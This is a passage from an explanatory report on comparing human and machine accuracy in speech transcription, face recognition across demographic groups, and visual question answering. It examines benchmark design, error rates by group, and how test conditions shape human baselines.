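Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. A system could therefore have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's system, which had a WER of 5.9 percent for the familiar speakers and 7.5 percent for the four new ones. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, had almost the same gap, at 6.0 and 7.7 percent, so the four new speakers were probably just harder to understand. Four people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the overlap, though a large one is unlikely.

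People and software also tended to struggle with the same speakers. At a speech technology conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had made. The visitors were right in 53 percent of 353 attempts, which is not significantly better than guessing.

*Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) sorted the errors in the same transcripts by type and found clearer differences. People more often missed words, while the system more often replaced them with wrong ones. On CallHome the transcribers left out over 13 percent of conversational words such as "uh-huh". The system made far fewer omissions but was 80 percent more likely to make an error on a content word, such as a noun or verb. The human transcripts may therefore have been better than their WER suggests for someone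 who wants to know what the callers said.

Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce Microsoft's exact figures because the Microsoft researchers had not described in detail how they cleaned up the text. Mansfield's group applied its own rules and found CallHome error rates of 14.0 percent for people and 12.9 percent for the system. Scoring choices alone widened the system's lead from 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points.

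### Black and white speakers

Mansfield and colleagues note that the speakers on these telephone recordings do not represent the current US population. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They used 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender, and scored the systems against experts' transcripts.

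The average WER was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates, at 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's the highest, at 45 and 23 percent. The WER exceeded 50 percent, a level at which a transcript could be considered useless, for 23 percent of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6 percent of those of white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause of the higher error rates for Black speakers in the two main parts of speech recognition systems. The acoustic model links sounds to possible words, and the language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Each system's vocabulary covered 98 to 99 percent of the words that either group used. The companies' language models were not public, but three public ones predicted Black speakers' words slightly better on average than white speakers' words. The researchers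 then compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker said exactly the same words. Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, for instance 13 percent against 7 percent with Microsoft's system.

"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" concluded that the acoustic models caused the higher error rates for Black speakers, most likely because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a recording. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few such features, their median word error rate was 20 percent, close to the 18 and 15 percent at the two white sites.

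Grammar and vocabulary probably don't explain the gap, because the phrases were identical, but other differences remain. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and one set of interviews came from cassette tapes. The researchers also didn't test ordinary transcribers, so the study can't show whether people would have had a smaller gap. The experts had marked something as unintelligible in 16 percent of the recordings of Black speakers and 11 percent of those of white speakers, which suggests that people also found the recordings of Black speakers somewhat harder. Still, with a gap this large, software could match people on average and do much worse than they do for one group, a problem that also arises in face recognition.

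Some software still makes many errors when transcribing Black speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports word error rates between 28.5 and 56.4 percent for five open systems on conversational speech. These were small or older models, and the best of them was a very small version of Whisper, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems perform.

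### Asking people too coarse a question

A comparison can also underrate people because of the task researchers give them. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that people often perceive more than they can report. Someone who can't write down a muffled sentence may still know that it was speech, or recognise one word of it. A test that requires a full transcript can't detect this partial knowledge, so researchers may conclude that people heard nothing.

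Lepori and Firestone tested this with adversarial speech, which is audio that software recognises as words but people reportedly hear as noise. A program makes it by stripping a computer-generated voice of features that people rely on but the recognition software doesn't need. In earlier research, nobody managed to transcribe such clips, and the researchers called them unintelligible to people. Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method and gave listeners easier tasks than transcription. They ran five experiments with 100 online participants each, and fixed the design and analysis in advance. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent in every task.

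| Task | Correct answers, percent |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6 |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2 |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase, such as "It is no use crying over spilled" | 67.6 |
| The same, with the two options hidden until the clip has ended | 67.8 |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6 |

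The fourth experiment controlled for the possibility that seeing "milk" as an option helps people hear the rest of the phrase. Participants who played the clip only once, before they saw any options, still chose correctly 69.8 percent of the time.

These scores are well above chance but far from good comprehension. If participants either knew the answer to a sum or guessed blindly, 64.6 percent correct means they knew it about 29 percent of the time. Lepori and Firestone take the sums as evidence that people could understand every word, but hearing only part of a sum would help here too. Someone who catches only "six plus" can rule out any answer below six. The experiments refute the claim that people hear only noise, but the software still did much better on these clips.

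The same problem affects ordinary transcription. Xiong and colleagues suggest that their transcribers may have left out words they were unsure of. If asked to choose between two candidate words, the transcribers might have shown that they had heard something. Software can also hold information that its final transcript lacks. One of Microsoft's networks produced up to 500 candidate transcripts for each utterance, and taking the best candidate each time gave a WER of 2.7 percent on Switchboard. Finding the best candidates required the correct transcripts, so this test is far more generous than a choice between two words. Still, testing for partial information would raise the scores of both humans and software.

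### Current systems in noise

Current software can transcribe speech much more accurately than human listeners, even in noise. De Oliveira and colleagues had 20 people transcribe English recordings, which they could pause and replay, and gave the same recordings to several models. In the table, any word error rate (WER) above 100 percent appears as 100.

| WER, percent | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
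|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 4.9 | 14.4 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| wav2vec2 | 3.9 | 29.8 |
| QuartzNet | 5.4 | 41.8 |

Parakeet and Whisper were trained on very large speech collections that included noisy recordings, and in noise they made well under half as many errors as the listeners. The two simpler models did much worse than people. Part of Parakeet and Whisper's advantage may come from the instructions, which told people to mark incomprehensible speech instead of guessing, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of about nine points. The researchers describe the participants only as coming from diverse backgrounds, so the result may not extend to professional transcribers.

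An earlier test with native listeners had a similar result. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) played sentences in static or pub noise to speakers of British English. According to a University of Zurich summary, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the largest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The model was trained on more than 500 years of speech. When people missed part of a sentence, they tended to write a fragment, whereas Whisper was more likely to fill the gap with something completely wrong, so its errors may be harder for a reader to notice.

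A test in Arabic was less favourable to the software, and the result depended on which listeners it was compared with. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, mixed Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. In the loudest noise, ten blind listeners got 85 percent of words right, twenty listeners with typical sight and hearing got 60 percent, and ten people with hearing loss, tested without their hearing aids, got 25 percent. Whisper got 55 percent and a second system, TurboScribe, got 50 percent. The software did better than the people with hearing loss and worse than the blind listeners, and was not significantly different from the listeners with typical sight and hearing. The groups were small, and the separate error rates for questions and commands don't average to the overall figures, so only the broad ordering deserves much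 trust.

People still seem to have an advantage when the words don't form a sentence. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested recognition of New Jersey licence plate numbers read over damaged radio audio, and online workers generally did better than Whisper and Google's system. *Accented sentence and word recognition* compared Whisper with 75 people and found that the people were better at recognising words cut out of their sentences. Whisper may need a longer stretch of sound than people do, or its training data may contain few single words.

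### Accents and spontaneous speech

Accents still cause errors, but software doesn't always do worse than people on accented speech. In *Accented sentence and word recognition*, Whisper made more errors on Spanish-accented than on US-accented English. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, by Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, found that Whisper matched or exceeded human listeners' accuracy on English from second-language speakers. Whisper's answers differed substantially from the listeners' answers, especially in louder noise.

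Spontaneous speech is harder for software to transcribe than speech read aloud. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best system had a word error rate of about 2 percent on read speech and between 5 and 12 percent on spontaneous speech. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features*, found that the rate varied even within a group of thirteen men with non-standard British accents.

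Fewer recent studies compare software with careful human transcribers on such material. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared software output with human transcripts of 600 clips from US religious radio, and a second person also transcribed 100 of the clips. Measured against the first transcripts, the software's word error rate was 5.14 percent, twice the second person's 2.57 percent. The researchers call this gap modest.

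Recordings from homes are much harder to transcribe. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, cites an average word error rate of 17 percent in clean conditions and 62 percent in noisy ones. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that when two people talk at once, software often transcribes only the louder one, while human annotators typically get both right.

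A system that does well on normal speech can also fail abruptly when someone speaks differently. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation software and found that every system had a word error rate of at most 2.5 percent on normal speech. When the speech was whispered, four systems left out 26 to 32 percent of the words, while the rest left out at most 3 percent. For one of the four, the problem was how the testers had set up the audio before it reached the model.

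Familiarity with a speaker can matter more than general skill. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a model built for one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight people who didn't know the speaker made more than 100 errors per 100 letters. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71, and the best of them, with 42, was significantly more accurate than the model. That assistant already knew much of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face.

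## Face recognition: accuracy across groups of people

The best face recognition software now compares photographs of strangers more accurately than a typical trained specialist. But it works better for some groups of people than for others, as did the speech systems that made about twice as many errors with Black speakers. The rate of one kind of face recognition error can be more than 100 times higher for one group than for another.

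Face recognition software does two jobs. One-to-one verification compares two photographs, such as one of a traveller and the one in a passport, to check whether they show the same person. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a collection of faces, called a gallery, to find out who the person is.

In both jobs, the software converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, which the system's owner sets, the software declares a match. Two error rates describe how well this works:

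- **False match rate.** The share of comparisons between different people in which the software declares a match.
- **False non-match rate.** The share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person in which it fails to declare one.

If same-person pairs count as positives, the false non-match rate is one minus sensitivity and the false match rate is one minus specificity. A phone's owner can usually get past a false non-match by trying again, but a false match unlocks the phone for a stranger.

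### Photographs of celebrities

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reported that Facebook's system judged 97.35 percent of face pairs correctly on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark, compared with a published score of 97.53 percent for people. The gap is about 11 of the benchmark's 6,000 pairs, which is well within chance. As with the claims about ImageNet and telephone speech, the 97.35 percent came from a combination of networks. The best single network scored 97.00 percent.

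The benchmark consists of 13,323 web photographs of 5,749 celebrities. About 75 percent are men, and professional photographers took most of the pictures. A score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary people in snapshots or security footage. Taigman and colleagues also tried their system on YouTube videos, where blur and distance make faces harder to compare. It was 91.4 percent accurate, or 92.5 percent after about 100 wrong labels were corrected.

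The human score is also hard to interpret. The people saw cropped faces, which may have hidden useful clues such as hair. But they probably recognised some of the celebrities, and people are much better at matching faces they know.

A test of 6,000 pairs also cannot measure the very low false match rates that security requires. A system that falsely matched one pair of strangers in 30,000 would most likely make no false matches in the test.

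### Specialists, students and software

Phillips and colleagues (2018) made a more demanding comparison in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, giving the same difficult face pairs to five groups of people and to four neural networks developed between 2015 and 2017. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), a UNSW article by members of the team, describes three of the groups. Forensic examiners write reports on faces for courts, reviewers make quicker decisions on matters such as visa applications, and super-recognisers have a natural talent for faces. The other two were fingerprint examiners and undergraduate students.

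Participants rated each pair instead of answering yes or no, so the researchers could calculate an AUC for each person, with same-person pairs as the positive cases.

The three groups of face specialists did better than the fingerprint examiners and the students. All four networks scored within the human range, and the newest scored above the median forensic examiner but not above the best ones. People varied widely within every group, and four of the five groups included somebody with a perfect AUC of 1.

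The researchers then found that averaging several examiners' ratings gave much better results than using one examiner's alone, and that averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's was more accurate than averaging two examiners'. A laboratory that normally asks a second examiner for an opinion might do better to add software. But the examiners and the network had produced their ratings separately. An examiner who saw the software's score first might follow it, and much of the benefit could disappear.

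A trade association made a broader claim in 2020, that the best algorithms outperform the average of every human group, including examiners with unlimited time (Biometric Update, *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*). The 2018 results make that plausible for difficult comparisons of strangers' faces. Grother, a scientist who runs US government tests of the technology, says in his talk *Face Recognition* (2026) that software is "far superior" to people at comparing unfamiliar faces. He expects an especially large advantage when the people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar population. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins and siblings, and when a small feature proves that two photographs show different people.

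### Results for different groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the largest early comparison of the software's accuracy across groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four sets of US government records: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

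False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men with most algorithms, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. On mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians.

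Not all algorithms followed this pattern. Several from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters, although the study did not investigate causes. NIST also could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that such results cast doubt on claims of inherent bias. The results show that search algorithms can avoid large differences between groups, but most of the algorithms had them, so a buyer still needs results for the particular product.

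False non-match rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rates on mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others on the lower-quality border photographs. Better cameras and lighting might remove much of this difference, but they would not solve the problem of false matches, whose rates varied between groups even in good photographs.

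Grother and colleagues also point out that many journalists and researchers made face recognition look worse than the evidence justified by mistakenly citing two studies as proof that it fails on Black women. Those studies had tested software that guesses a person's gender from a single photograph and doesn't compare identities.

NIST did not test people on the same pairs, but earlier research had found that people's accuracy also varies with the race and sex of the faces.

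### How one error rate hides a tenfold difference

Suppose a developer tests a verification system on a million pairs of photographs. Each pair shows two different people from the same group, and the false match rate is ten times as high in group B as in group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False matches | 9 | 10 | 19 |
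| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 53,000 |

The developer could truthfully advertise a false match rate of 1 in 53,000, which is wrong for both groups. Group B accounts for a tenth of the comparisons but more than half of the false matches. If the test had included equal numbers from each group, the same software would have made 55 false matches, almost three times as many.

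The owner would have to raise the threshold to bring group B's rate down to 1 in 100,000. The software would then fail to recognise genuine users from both groups more often.

A test also needs many comparisons from each group, including small groups. With only 10,000 comparisons from group B, the developer would expect one false match on average, but more than a third of such tests would show none.

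Researchers can hide such a difference unintentionally. According to Grother and colleagues, most academic studies compare false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate instead of a fixed threshold. If researchers give each group its own threshold so that false matches are equally common, the tenfold difference disappears from the results. A passport gate normally uses one threshold for everybody, so a useful report gives both error rates for each group at that threshold.

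### Recent results from NIST

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives results by group for each verification algorithm that developers submit. For the March 2025 tables, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to produce an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then measured the false match rate in 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes, using pairs of people from the same group.

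Grother presented an example in June 2026 from an algorithm that the company Innovatrics had submitted in March 2023. The threshold was the same for everyone.

| Pairs of different people | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. At a gate with this software and threshold, an older Nigerian woman using the passport of a randomly chosen older Nigerian woman would get through about once in 72 attempts.

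Even the false match rate for young Polish men is about twice the overall rate, probably because the overall rate includes pairs who look less alike because they differ in age, sex or origin. An earlier US government study, which Grother and colleagues cite, found about a hundred times as many false matches when it paired people by age, sex and race as when it paired them at random. A developer can therefore get a very low false match rate by testing random pairs, although real impostors are likely to choose the documents of people who resemble them.

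Grother chose these groups to show the extremes, and newer algorithms may do better. But high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee similar results across groups. CloudWalk's verification algorithm, which he presents as the most accurate of December 2020, also had false match rates that varied by more than a factor of 100.

The ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates can also mislead. An algorithm with error rates from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 has a ratio of 100. Another, with rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, has a ratio of only 10 but is worse for every group. NIST's table gives the best and worst rates beside the ratio, so readers can spot such cases.

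Current software is nevertheless very good at finding people. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, and algorithms ranked it first when he searched with other photographs, including one in full profile. This demonstration involved only one man, but no human could do the same task from memory. Grother says the remaining errors mostly involve very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries.

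### Searches by shops and police

False matches become more likely as a gallery grows. If the software compares a stranger's photograph separately with each of N people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. When the result is small, it is close to N × FMR. Grother gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of 1 in a million. Each innocent visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors would cause about five a day. Some search algorithms work differently, and their rate of false alarms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

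The make-up of the gallery also affects how many false matches each group has. In another of Grother's examples, a gallery contains 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If the owner searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery, and nobody matches a person from the other group, the software will produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger one. The smaller group, a fifth of the gallery, has 96 percent of the false matches.

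In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The FTC reported that Rite Aid's system had generated thousands of false matches.

Police often use face searches to find leads. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and an officer examines them. If the person in the photograph isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and only the officer can prevent a mistake. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, which both followed face searches.

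People find it difficult to check the lists of candidates that a face recognition search returns. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* used a test that imitates this task as passport officers do it. Students scored 46 percent, forensic examiners 69 percent and super-recognisers 76 percent. On a separate test with pairs of photographs, the same three types of participant scored 82, 90 and 97 percent. The researchers describe super-recognisers and examiners as equally accurate, but they tested only seven super-recognisers, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

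NIST's tests include software sold to police, such as Clearview AI's. In one test, NIST used border photographs taken ten years after a person's first picture to search for that person in a gallery of 1.6 million people. Among people first photographed as young teenagers, Clearview's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the females and 22.3 percent of the males. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms did much better with teenagers. These results measure only the algorithm, but the accuracy of a police search also depends on the quality of the suspect's picture and on the officer who reviews the possible matches.

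### The case against IntelliVision

In December 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision Technologies, a Californian developer, over claims about its face recognition software. The company had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces, and that its technology could not be fooled by a photograph or video of someone's face.

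The company's own NIST results contradicted the first two claims. It had submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and according to the FTC's complaint, their error rates differed by region of birth and sex. None ranked among NIST's 100 best algorithms by false non-match rate on December 19, 2023. A lower rank doesn't prove that software is poor, since many algorithms may have similar error rates, but it undermines a claim to be among the most accurate. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) relied on the same ranking when he supported the charge about accuracy.

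According to the FTC, the company also exaggerated its training claim. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and then created variants of those images. Variants can help software cope with changes in lighting or angle, but they don't add new people.

The FTC voted 5-0 to approve the final order in January 2025. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fake faces. The company may not make any claim about effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias unless it has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing". The proposed order, as quoted by the law firm Covington & Burling, required the testing to substantiate the particular claim. The order lasts 20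 years and requires the company to keep records of its tests, according to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

The evidence IntelliVision needs therefore depends on what it claims. Overall error rates could support a claim about general accuracy if the test resembles the advertised use. A claim of equal performance would need both error rates for each group, measured at the threshold customers use and with enough comparisons to detect a meaningful difference. No test could establish that bias is exactly zero. Even if a group had no false matches in 100,000 comparisons, its true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000.

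The order is a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, and its terms bind only IntelliVision. Other developers can still learn from the terms what evidence the FTC may demand for similar advertising. Unlike voluntary reporting checklists, the terms are legally enforceable. IntelliVision may continue to sell its software, but it needs adequate tests before advertising the software as accurate or unbiased.

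## Visual question answering: how test conditions change the human score

In visual question answering (VQA), a person or an AI system answers a question about a picture, such as "What is the color of the clock?" The AI systems are vision-language models, which take in images and text, and developers often compare their benchmark results with a human score. In the ImageNet and telephone speech cases, the human score depended on which people the researchers tested, but in VQA the same group of people can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how the researchers show them the pictures.

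### What 101 benchmark reports disclose

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the California Institute of Technology, reviewed the papers that introduced 101 VQA benchmarks. The list of benchmarks came from VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit for testing vision-language models, as of January 2026. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry.

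Of the 101 reports, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 had one but didn't give the number of people tested. Only one report gave a time limit for the people tested. According to the audit, only one, for the V* benchmark, gave the screen resolution. That entry may be a misreading, because the paper that introduced the benchmark (Wu and Xie, 2023) gives the average resolution of the photographs but not of any screen.

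Benchmark makers often include a human score only to show that people can answer the questions, and 40 of the 47 scores in the audit were above 70 percent. The missing details therefore don't show that the human tests were careless, but they matter once somebody uses the score as the level a model has to beat.

### Four ways of looking at the same pictures

To measure how much viewing conditions matter, Kang and colleagues drew 96 questions at random from each of ten benchmark subsets, 960 in all. Some questions are about small details in large photographs, and others are about negation or the positions of objects. Because the benchmarks offer two to five answers per question, the researchers kept only the right answer and one random wrong answer for each.

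Online participants first matched the size of a box on the screen to a credit card, which let the researchers control the physical size of the pictures (2.5, 4.2 or 6.7 inches wide). Each picture either disappeared after 80 milliseconds or stayed until the participant pressed a key. Eighty milliseconds is long enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes. The question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it. A patch of visual noise followed every picture.

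The study collected 35,136 answers from 153 people. Of these, 100 answered the two-option questions online and 20 answered them in a laboratory. The other 33 answered 192 of the questions online with their original options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the online groups. Its last column shows how many of 20 models scored higher than people on the full set of two-option questions.

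| Viewing condition | Two options, all 960 questions | Two options, 192 questions | Original options, same 192 | Models ahead of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, question after | 66.9 | 59.2 | 41.1 | 13 |
| 80 ms, question before and after | 68.7 | 62.3 | 41.5 | 13 |
| Own pace, question after | 75.8 | 67.2 | 51.0 | 7 |
| Own pace, question before and after | 81.0 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 6 |

Kang and colleagues call the last condition guided search. It gave the highest human score on every benchmark, and its overall score was 14 points higher than when people got only a glimpse of the image and saw the question afterwards. The gap ranged from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe to 24.4 on RealWorldQA. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people had unlimited time to look, but only 1.8 points in a glimpse, when they had no time to search.

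The raw percentages understate the effect because they include lucky guesses. After the same correction for blind guessing used for the spoken sums in the speech experiments, people appear to have known about 34 percent of the answers when they saw the question only after a glimpse of the image, and about 62 percent under guided search.

Restoring the original answer options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, a larger change in the raw score than the viewing conditions produced, but mostly by removing lucky guesses. These questions have four options on average, so guessing scores about 25 percent instead of the 50 percent expected with two options. By the same calculation, people under guided search knew roughly 47 percent of the answers with two options and 44 percent with the original ones. The number of options would badly distort a comparison between people and models only if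 it differed between them.

Seven of the 20 models beat people who glimpsed the picture but lost to people who searched it. The other 13 had the same result against both groups. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model tested, scored 93.5 percent and beat people in all four conditions. Six models of a simpler type, which process the picture without reference to the question, scored between 57 and 64 percent and lost in all four. When the researchers withheld the pictures, every model's score fell to between 49 and 60 percent, so the high scores depended on the pictures. Many of the 20 models are small or old, so the counts in the table are a poor guide to how today's strongest systems compare with people.

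Researchers can't replace human testing with a model's predictions of how people would answer. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each viewing condition, such as after seeing the picture for only 80 milliseconds. The accuracy of the predictions varied by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 points for real people.

Viewing time also changed the result of a comparison in object recognition. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, asked 25 people to sort 600 photographs into ten categories. The photographs came from ObjectNet, the test built to remove background clues. People were right 86 percent of the time after seeing a photograph for 50 milliseconds and 92 percent after 200. The best model, CoCa, beat them at the shorter time, though the statistical evidence for this was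 weak, and only matched them at the longer one. Kul and Wills chose 200 milliseconds to limit people to the fast first stage of visual processing, which most resembles how the older networks in their test work. They say it doesn't measure the best people can do.

### Why people scored 99 percent on V* in one study and 61 in another

V* has 191 questions about details in large, crowded photographs, such as whether a broom is to the left or right of a folded chair. Wu and Xie built it to show that models often miss such details because they process a shrunken copy of the image. They reported that humans scored 98.95 percent and GPT-4V, then a leading model, scored 55 percent. Their own system, which searched the image piece by piece, scored 75 percent.

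In the Caltech experiment, people scored 48.0 percent on V* questions after a glimpse, which is no better than guessing, and 60.6 percent under guided search. By the calculation above, people under guided search knew only about a fifth of the answers. A model that scored 80 percent would be far below the published human score but far above the human scores in this experiment.

Neither the answer format nor the choice of questions can explain why people scored lower in Kang and colleagues' test. Wu and Xie gave four options for 115 of their questions and two for the other 76. Kang and colleagues always gave two, which should have raised the human score. People in Wu and Xie's test scored 98.95 percent on 191 questions, which means they got two wrong. Even if both of those questions were among the 96 that Kang and colleagues drew, the original score on that sample would have been about 98 percent.

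The pictures' small display size is a more plausible cause. The photographs average 2246 by 1582 pixels, but participants saw them at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in. At that width, an object 40 pixels across is about 3 millimetres wide, and at the smallest display size it is about 1 millimetre. Wu and Xie don't describe how their human participants viewed the photographs, but anyone with the original file could have enlarged it, and that alone might explain a nearly perfect score.

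Across all ten benchmarks, the largest pictures raised accuracy by only 2.7 points over the smallest. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because many of the other questions concern large objects, and the V* details may have been too small at every size. The questions people got wrong fit the explanation better. Kang and colleagues counted cases where a model was right and most people under guided search were wrong. For the eleven strongest models, 76 percent of these cases came from V*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, which supplied 30 percent of the questions.

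On the questions that people missed, accuracy was 18 points lower under guided search than after a glimpse. This doesn't show that looking longer was useless, because the researchers chose these questions for their low scores under guided search. Each question had only about six answers in that condition, so some of the scores were low by chance. Chance also raised some of the high selection frequencies in the ImageNet replication.

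Two other features of the experiment probably lowered human scores, on V* and elsewhere. People who could look for as long as they liked typically looked for only about two seconds, a short time to search a crowded photograph. The picture also disappeared before they answered, so they had to rely on memory, whereas the models had the image available while they answered.

Kang and colleagues plan a version with zoom but did not run one, so nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed. They warn against treating guided search as the limit of human ability. For V*, the 60.6 percent score measures what people can make out in a small picture at a quick look. The published 98.95 percent may well be closer to what they can do with the full photograph, but other researchers can't reproduce it without knowing the test conditions.

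The researchers could check two other published human scores, and their result was close to only one of them. On Winoground, which tests whether people can match captions to pictures, guided search gave 87.5 percent, close to the published 89.5. On MMVP it gave 82.5 percent, against a published 95.7. The real gap on MMVP is wider than 13 points, because the published score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right.

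Zooming matters more now that models can do it. *LogT* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used tool that lets a model crop and enlarge part of an image before answering, and reports tests of models using it on V*. If a developer compared such a model's score with the human score of 60.6 percent, only the model would have been able to zoom in.

### A difference that disappeared

Mismatched conditions can also make people and machines seem to differ in how they see. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined one such finding in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues had cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. A crop that nearly everyone recognised could become unrecognisable to most people after one more small reduction.

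Ullman and colleagues called the size of this drop the recognition gap. If 90 percent of people recognise the smallest usable crop and 20 percent recognise the next one down, the gap is 0.7. The average gap for people was 0.71, while computer vision systems tested on the same crops had a gap of only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features critical for recognition that the systems lacked.

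Although both sides saw the same crops, the comparison was unfair because the researchers had selected those crops by finding the point at which people failed. A system that fails at a different point will show little change there. Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a neural network in place of the people, shrinking each picture until the network failed. On these crops the network's recognition gap was 0.99. An earlier study had found that people had the smaller gap on crops chosen by a machine, the reverse of the 2016 result.

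The 0.99 figure doesn't mean that the network is more sensitive than people to small changes. The search stops when the network's confidence in the right answer falls below one half, so some drop is guaranteed, and the drop will be large if the network is nearly always either very sure or very unsure. Selecting crops at the point where people fail also guarantees a drop for people. The experiment removes the evidence for a difference in sensitivity, but people and the network still rely on different details to recognise an object.

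A benchmark can be biased in the same way if its makers choose questions that one side gets wrong. Wu and Xie collected an extra set of 17 questions that GPT-4V failed and their own system answered correctly. That set can illustrate a weakness in GPT-4V, but it can't show which system sees better overall.

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist of five points for comparing people and machines:

1. Isolate the property under study, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
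2. Make the test conditions as similar as possible, and state the differences that remain.
3. Don't assume that a method which is enough to solve a task is the only way to solve it.
4. Test whether a finding holds for other tasks and images.
5. Don't assume that a machine solves a task in the way a person would.

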